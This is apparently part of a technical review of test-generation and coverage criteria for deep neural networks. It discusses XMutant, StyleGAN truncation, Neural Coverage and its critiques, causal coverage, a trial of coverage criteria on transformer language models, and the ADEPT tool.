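A tool can also avoid generative models entirely. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *XMutant*, represent a digit by curves and control points, as DeepJanus does, but replace its random moves with guided ones. XMutant computes a heatmap $H$ of the pixels that matter most to the network's answer, using saliency methods based on derivatives. It assigns pixels to control points and gives each control point the weight

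$$w_k = \sum_i \frac{H(p_i)}{\max(1, d_i)}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from pixel $p_i$ to the point. If a point had two pixels, one with heat 0.8 at distance 2 and one with heat 0.3 at distance 1, its weight would be 0.7. XMutant picks a point at random, favouring high weights, and moves it towards the centre of the heat around it. It then redraws the digit and repeats until the network errs.

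With its two best heatmap methods, XMutant made the network misclassify 74% to 77% of the MNIST seeds after 200 moves, compared with 15% for DeepJanus. The direction of the moves mattered most, since the rates fell to 21% and 24% when XMutant chose points the same way but moved them in random directions.

Ten people then tried to read the misclassified digits. They recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% still had the intended label, so roughly three in ten reported failures were not failures of the network. SelfOracle had accepted about 95% of the images. DeepJanus's digits did worse with the human readers, and their quality fell as the number of moves grew.

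XMutant also tests a driving network by reshaping the road in a simulator. A failure means the car leaves the road, which can be verified without a label. After ten moves, the best version had caused failures on 87% of the roads, compared with 51% for random changes, though both reached 95% by 40 moves. Such tests avoid the label problem, but only for tasks with a simulator and a clear definition of failure.

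### What a generator cannot draw

A generative model trained without images of snowy roads probably won't generate one, so a search that uses it and finds no failures has only covered roads like those in its training data. This problem is worst when the tested network was trained on the same images, because the generator then can't supply the situations missing from the network's training. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this in Detect by starting with generators trained on larger and more varied collections.

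The settings that make images look good can widen the gap. StyleGAN users often apply truncation, which moves an image's latent representation $w$ towards the average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the images unchanged, and smaller values make them more typical. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured the effect on tests near the boundary between two classes. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 tests as valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with $\psi = 0.6$, but the average visual difference between the accepted tests fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On Cifar-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 and the difference fell from 0.424 to 0.383.

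Truncation therefore removes some bad images, but also the unusual ones that a tester most needs. Detect used $\psi = 0.7$ for faces and dogs and 0.5 for cars. Finding no failures at such settings is little evidence that a model can handle a face or a car that looks nothing like the average.

### Failures met in use

The argument for these tools is that realistic test inputs should resemble the ones a network will fail on after release. The experiments with HyNeA, Detect and XMutant measure whether people recognise the images, how close the images are to existing data, or whether retraining helps on similar tests. They do not test whether the images resemble inputs that cause failures after release. Weissl and colleagues, for example, made a driving network miss objects in generated street scenes, but did not compare those scenes with errors recorded on real roads.

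Speth and colleagues come somewhat closer to a direct comparison because they inserted faults deliberately and so knew the defects in advance. But they chose those faults, which may differ from the defects that ordinary training produces. A direct comparison would need a log of failures from a deployed network and tests generated before anyone had seen that log.

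## Redesigned coverage criteria and their trial on language models, 2023 to 2026

The correlation studies gave testers little reason to trust criteria that count single neurons. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit, because the neurons of a layer process an input together. They presented their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2023. NLC measures how much the outputs of a whole layer vary across the tests.

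Yuan and colleagues started from eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should use the neurons' exact outputs instead of sorting them into "on" and "off". It should also reflect how neurons vary together, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and where those outputs are dense or sparse. The other four requirements are practical. The criterion should be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations on fast hardware, update with little computation when a new test arrives, and need no settings. By their own scoring, NLC meets all eight requirements and none of twelve earlier criteria does. But they wrote the requirements and the criterion together, and none of the eight requires a higher score to go with finding more faults.

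### Variance in place of thresholds

For one neuron, NLC uses the variance of its outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons $i$ and $j$, it uses the covariance

$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

where $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tests. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. When $i = j$, it is the variance. NLC adds up the absolute values of all these numbers in a layer of $m_l$ neurons, divides by how many there are, and sums over the layers:

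$$\mathrm{NLC}(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \big|\varsigma^{\,l}_{ij}\big|$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output (0, 0) on one test and (4, 4) on another. Both variances and the covariance are 4, so the layer's NLC is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is already 100%, but a third test with outputs (10, 10) would raise NLC to 16.9.

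If the tester instead adds tests with outputs (0, 4) and (4, 0), the covariance drops to 0 and NLC falls by half, to 2, even though the tests now include every combination of low and high outputs. Yuan and colleagues knew that new tests can lower a variance, so their program counts a new test only if it raises the score.

### The evidence for NLC

Yuan and colleagues built three test sets meant to differ in variety. The most varied set was the ordinary test images. The other two sets were noisy copies of 100 of these images, one the same size as the original set and the other ten times as large. They argue that a good criterion should rank the original images first and the smaller set of copies last. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data for a ResNet50 on Cifar-10.

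| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 copies of 100 images | 10,000 copies of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC, $k = 100$ | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| NBC | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| Top-k patterns, $k = 10$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The largest set scored highest on all the older criteria, and the number of top-k patterns equalled the number of images. NLC produced the expected order here and on the six other classifiers, one of which classifies film reviews by sentiment.

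It did the same on BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. For the version trained on Cifar-10, 3,200 inputs from all ten classes scored 654, while 16,000 inputs from only five classes scored 281. Most other criteria gave the larger set the higher score.

Adversarial images also raised NLC. On the ResNet50, adversarial versions of the Cifar-10 test images made with PGD raised it by 8.6, compared with 1.0 for the originals. To check whether the errors or only the disturbance raised NLC, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attack but kept the network's answers unchanged. These images raised NLC by only 0.2. NBC, however, rose more for 1,000 harmlessly altered images from Carlini and Wagner's attack than for all 10,000 ordinary ones. The control supports NLC, but not conclusively, because the images whose answers stayed the same may be the ones whose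 activations changed least.

The calculation is fast. NLC took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 Cifar-10 images, compared with 8.3 for KMNC and 432.5 for distance-based surprise coverage.

### Causal coverage

In 2023 Zhenlan Ji and three co-workers, including Yuan and Wang, proposed another redesign, causal coverage, and released the code as *DL_CC*. Causal coverage treats the network as a graph in which each connection between neighbouring layers is a possible causal link, and measures the share of connections whose effect shows up in the tests' activations. Correlation alone would count too many connections as covered. Suppose neurons A and B always rise together, but only B influences neuron C. A and C then also rise together, although A has no effect on C. To avoid this mistake, the method shrinks the contributions of the other neurons in A's layer, most strongly for those that vary most with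 A, recalculates C, and tests whether C still depends on A. In this example B is the only other neuron, so its contribution is removed and the connection from A to C stays uncovered. *Causality driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems*, a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the same motive, that spurious relationships in data can mislead methods based on correlation. Because causal coverage depends on a statistical test whose result can change as more data arrive, the definition doesn't guarantee that coverage never falls.

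### Monotonicity, order and an upper bound

At ICSE 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argued that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped to invent surprise coverage, one of the measures that NLC was supposed to improve on. They say that a coverage criterion needs three properties:

- **Monotonicity.** Adding tests must never lower coverage. If every test in $X$ is also in $Y$, then $f(X) \le f(Y)$.
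- **Order independence.** The same tests must give the same coverage in any order.
- **A known upper bound.** The tester must be able to tell how much remains to be covered and when to stop.

The formula that makes NLC cheap to update also shows why it isn't monotonic. Suppose the first $a$ tests have mean outputs $\mu_A$ and covariances $\Sigma_A$, and $b$ new tests have $\mu_B$ and $\Sigma_B$. Together they have

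$$\Sigma = \frac{a\,\Sigma_A + b\,\Sigma_B}{a+b} + \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2}\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The first term averages the spread of the two groups, and the second adds the distance between their means. New tests with the same mean and a smaller spread therefore lower the total variance. In Kim and colleagues' example, a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to (2 × 100 + 2 × 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set still contains the first two tests, and it may even be better if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

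Counting only increases prevents the fall, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. With the same four outputs added one at a time, NLC can end at three different values:

| Order of the tests | Score after each test | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | 0, 100, rejected, rejected | 100 |
| +10, −5, −10, +5 | 0, 56.3, 72.2, rejected | 72.2 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | 0, 25, 38.9, 62.5 | 62.5 |

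Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order on the networks from the original study by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on Cifar-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are too small to change the result of the comparison with the noisy copies, where the original ImageNet images scored more than ten times as high. But they matter to a tester who is choosing between two similar test sets or checking whether newly added tests helped.

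NLC also has no maximum. The increase in NLC from the ordinary test images ranged from 0.61 for a MobileNet on Cifar-10 to 20,327.5 for a VGG-16 on ImageNet, so a tester can't judge from the number alone whether the tests are adequate. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to make the score as high as they can. They point out that reaching the maximum of the older criteria means little either, since the Cifar-10 training images alone bring neuron coverage to 100% on a ResNet50 at a threshold of 0.2.

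Two of the eight requirements, that a criterion use exact outputs and that it have no settings, explain the missing bound. Reporting a percentage requires a finite list of things to cover, and making that list from a continuous range means choosing how to divide it, which the two requirements rule out. Surprise adequacy was also unbounded until its inventors added an upper limit and buckets, and the limit proved hard to set.

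A continuous measure could still have the first two properties. For the four tests above, the distance between the neuron's lowest and highest output is 20 regardless of the order of the tests, and adding tests can never reduce it. Kim and colleagues suggest looking for such measures based on volume, although they may require a lot of computation for many neurons.

Together, the three properties ensure only that a tester can use the score to track progress, not that the criterion is good. Neuron coverage has all three, and DeepXplore still brought it to 100% with nine seeds.

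### What the sum leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object to summing the covariances. A covariance matrix describes how a layer's outputs vary together, but very different matrices can have the same sum. The sum also counts the covariance of each pair of neurons twice, as $\varsigma_{ij}$ and $\varsigma_{ji}$, but each variance only once.

They suggest using the determinant of the table instead, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. In the earlier two-neuron example, the determinant is 0 for the tests (0, 0) and (4, 4), whose outputs lie on a line. It rises to 16 when the tests include all four combinations, whereas NLC fell by half. The geometric diversity measure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues uses a similar idea.

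Besides requiring the extra computation that Kim and colleagues mention, the determinant is 0 whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or when any neuron gives the same output on every test. A layer of 2,000 neurons would need at least 2,001 tests to score above 0, and one permanently inactive ReLU neuron would keep the score at 0. A usable version would have to drop such neurons or compress the outputs first. Kim and colleagues present the determinant as a promising direction rather than a full solution, since it does not fix the other problems.

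Adding up the numbers from all layers is also a problem because some layers produce much larger numbers than others. In every combination of network and dataset that Kim and colleagues checked, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately, as code coverage tools do with files, or at least putting the layers on a common scale.

The last layer of these classifiers outputs the class scores. Yuan and colleagues clearly included it, because they count 990 more neurons in the ImageNet networks, which have 1,000 classes, than in the Cifar-10 ones, which have ten. NLC therefore mostly measures how widely the class scores vary, which a tester could measure without looking inside the network. This may also explain why PGD images raised NLC much more than images from Carlini and Wagner's attack did. On the ResNet50, the increases were 22.9 and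 2.4 when both attacks started from training images. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed, so it tends to produce extreme scores, while the other attack looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the answer.

### Coverage and the power to reveal failures

Yuan and colleagues had assumed that test sets with more failures should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reject the assumption, and the parking program from the first section shows why. Its discount should begin at exactly 24 hours, but the program applies it only to longer stays. A test with a 24-hour stay fails because the program skips the line that applies the discount. A test with a 30-hour stay executes every line and passes, so the failing test has lower coverage than the passing one.

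A set of adversarial images can cause thousands of errors and still leave most ordinary inputs untested, so its coverage need not be higher than that of a broad set the network handles well. Defenders of coverage can make the same point against the earlier correlation studies. The point also removes an argument for NLC, without supporting any rival criterion.

Kim and colleagues support their objections with three small experiments. In the first, they created 101 faulty versions of a Cifar-10 classifier by imitating developers' mistakes and counted how many each test set detected. The ordinary test images detected 44, and images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answer detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had treated the altered images as the weaker set. The difference of two is very small, and it isn't clear that both papers made the same comparison, because Yuan and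 colleagues' altered set had only a tenth as many images as the ordinary set, and Kim and colleagues don't give the size of theirs.

The second experiment tested whether noisy copies of 100 images are less varied than the full test set. Kim and colleagues compared the average distribution of neuron activations in the two sets, using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical. The difference was 0.00008 when the 100 images came from different clusters and 0.0114 when they all came from one. In the third experiment, they sorted the Cifar-10 test images into 40 clusters and picked one image from each. These 40 images represented the variety of the full set by a measure of how well a test set covers the clusters, but this follows almost directly from picking one image per cluster. Both results show that a small, well-chosen sample can represent the full set in some respects, but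 such a sample can match the average distribution or reach every cluster and still be less varied because it lacks most rare inputs.

They recommend measuring how a criterion's score changes across test sets that detect different numbers of known faults, rather than deciding in advance which test set should score higher. Ideally, these would be faults that developers really made, but no good collection of them exists yet, so they recommend using deliberately inserted faults for now.

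### NLC as a guide for generating tests

A test generator only has to pick the more promising of two inputs, so its coverage criterion does not need an upper bound. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can be useful for this purpose and do not object to the design of Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment.

In that experiment, each run started from 1,000 images and lasted 10,000 rounds or six hours. In each round, the fuzzer picked an image and tried up to 50 random changes, such as blurring, rotating or restyling. It kept the first mutant that stayed within the permitted amount of change and increased coverage under the criterion. The table gives the number of failures among the kept mutants for a ResNet50 on each dataset.

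| Guidance | Cifar-10, failures / kept | ImageNet, failures / kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| KMNC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| TensorFuzz's distance measure | 37 / 52 | 7,902 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC found the most failures, and on ImageNet those failures covered 732 wrong classes, compared with 595 for the random fuzzer. Unlike many similar studies, this one includes a run without coverage guidance. NLC clearly outperformed that run, while neuron coverage and KMNC did much worse than it.

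The comparison with the random run is uneven, however. The random run accepted the first mutant in every round, while the guided fuzzer could reject up to 49 before keeping one, and the failure count excludes rejected mutants. The results therefore show that mutants that raise NLC are more likely to fool the network, but not that guided fuzzing finds more failures for the same number of mutants generated.

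NLC may also have selected the most heavily altered images, because these tend to produce unusual outputs. Like MindSpore's fuzzer, the published algorithm checks each mutant only against its parent. NLC's images scored slightly higher than the random ones on two automatic measures of naturalness, but Yuan and colleagues didn't ask people whether the images still showed the same objects. A fairer control would also try up to 50 changes and keep the mutant that differs most from its seed.

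### Seven criteria on language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from images. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested coverage on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has an attention module, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

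The trial used BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a LLaMA model. Four of the six tasks were classification: news topic, film review sentiment, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarising. The criteria were NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causal coverage and two versions of NLC. Plain NLC uses the variance of all tests, while NLC+ counts only increases.

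Ren and colleagues treated the outputs of both modules as neurons and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. This gives one number per neuron for texts of any length, but it can hide large outputs on single tokens. A neuron that outputs 5 on one token and 0 on 99 others averages 0.05 and counts as inactive at all the thresholds they used.

### Wrong answers and mere noise

The first experiment separated the effect of model errors from the effect of new inputs. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or 5,000 noisy versions, which did not. Both sets used the same kind of edits, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow" or "medicine" as "medicwne". The table shows the average rise in coverage, in percentage points, for the models that generate text from left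 to right, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

| Criterion | Rise from noisy texts | Rise from adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, $k = 100$ | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the rise came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% elsewhere. Their published averages for all three types of transformer, excluding the two versions of NLC, give 0.27 percentage points. If the experiment had left out the noisy texts, NBC's 22-point rise would have made it look like an excellent detector of errors.

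The small difference is statistically significant for several criteria, and for causal coverage on all three types of model. But the errors may not be the cause. An attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so the adversarial texts may contain more edits, and Ren and colleagues don't report matching the number of edits.

When Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts, plain NLC fell, for example from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 on LLaMA, while NLC+ rose in some cases and fell in others. A score that counts only increases can't fall if the new tests come after the old ones, so these drops must reflect the order of the texts, as Ren's team concludes. The problem Kim and colleagues had measured on images therefore also affects language models.

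### Variety and balance

Ren and colleagues then repeated the comparison between an original test set and noisy copies of a small part of it. Again the original should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. With eleven settings of the criteria and three models, they report this order in 26 of 33 cases. The correct number is 25, because they counted a case in which NLC+ scored the original set (0.479) below the larger set of copies (0.481).

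The results nearly reverse those of Yuan and colleagues. NBC and SNAC had failed this comparison on images, but they produced the expected order on all three language models. The two versions of NLC had always produced it on images, but after the correction they did so in only two of six cases. The kind of noise probably explains the change in NBC and SNAC. Random noise in an image can easily push neurons outside the range seen in training, so noisy copies score high on these criteria. A misspelt or replaced word seems to have this effect less often. A criterion's success at measuring variety thus depends on how the experimenter makes the repetitive test set.

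In the last comparison, on the balance of categories, Ren and colleagues measured coverage for 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 divided equally between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The first step is a weak test, since most of these criteria tend to rise with the number of inputs. The second is better because both sets are the same size. On LLaMA, NBC rose from 32.7% to 45.0% when half of the texts came from a second category.

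This result fits earlier ones on images, where neuron coverage and KMNC rose with the number of classes. But the comparison is between complete imbalance and perfect balance, and a tester is more likely to face a 60–40 split. Counting the labels or the model's answers would also show the balance.

### Fuzzing with text

Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. Each run made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 seeds.

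| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56% and the introduction as 3.35%. The table supports the first figure, which is in percentage points. The share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% with the random fuzzer to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. The gain from neuron coverage alone was 15 texts in 10,000, which could easily be due to chance.

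As with DeepHunter, the guided fuzzer may do better only because it can combine several edits. According to Ren and colleagues, it puts a text back in the queue if the text raises coverage, while the random fuzzer edits only the original texts. This would also explain the differences between the criteria. Neuron coverage starts close to its maximum on some models, so few texts can raise it and the guided fuzzer behaves almost like the random one. When the fuzzer uses three criteria together, a text returns to the queue if it raises any of them, so more texts get a second edit.

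The gain also has to justify the time it takes. At its success rate of 15.89%, the random fuzzer would need about 2,900 more texts to find as many adversarial ones as the combined criteria. If the 265 seconds are the extra time that coverage takes, random fuzzing could catch up by testing those texts at eleven per second, a rate most of these models could easily handle. For translation and summarising, the combined criteria took over two hours and lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random edits.

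### Old models and current ones

Five of the six models date from 2018 and 2019 and have between 12 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The sixth, LLaMA, is from 2023 and has 7 billion. The leading language models in use in late 2026 are several generations newer. They hold long conversations and carry out multi-step software tasks, while most of Ren and colleagues' experiments involved sorting short texts into two to four classes.

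Ren and colleagues argue that model size makes little difference, because the criteria passed about as many comparisons on BERT, with 110 million parameters, as on LLaMA. But they compared only one model of each size, and the models also differed in design, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

NLC is also hard to scale because it needs a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, which means 100 million numbers for a layer of 10,000 neurons. All the criteria need the model's activations, so outsiders cannot compute them for commercial models whose developers keep the weights private. Ren and colleagues suggest measuring only selected layers or tokens. They also suggest designing criteria around the attention calculation, parts of which their definition of a neuron leaves out.

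### One interface for competing measures

Comparing criteria is laborious because each comes with its own code, preparation and settings. In 2025, Guo and colleagues listed standardised evaluation and tool support among the field's needs. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, August 2026) put many of the measures behind one command-line interface. The tester supplies a network, a test set and, where necessary, training data, and the program returns a score and the time taken. It stores intermediate results such as activation ranges, so scoring a second test set takes less work.

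ADEPT includes neuron coverage, the *DeepGauge* criteria, surprise adequacy, mutation scores, boundary coverage and input distribution coverage. Boundary coverage measures how tests are placed around the borders between classes. Input distribution coverage uses a VAE to describe each input by a few latent features, then counts the combinations of feature values in the test set. ADEPT does not include NLC or causal coverage, though developers can add new measures. For measures that need access to the network, it supports only models built with the Keras library, whereas Ren and colleagues' language models run on PyTorch. Kao and colleagues describe how the tool works but do not use it to test which measures find the most faults.
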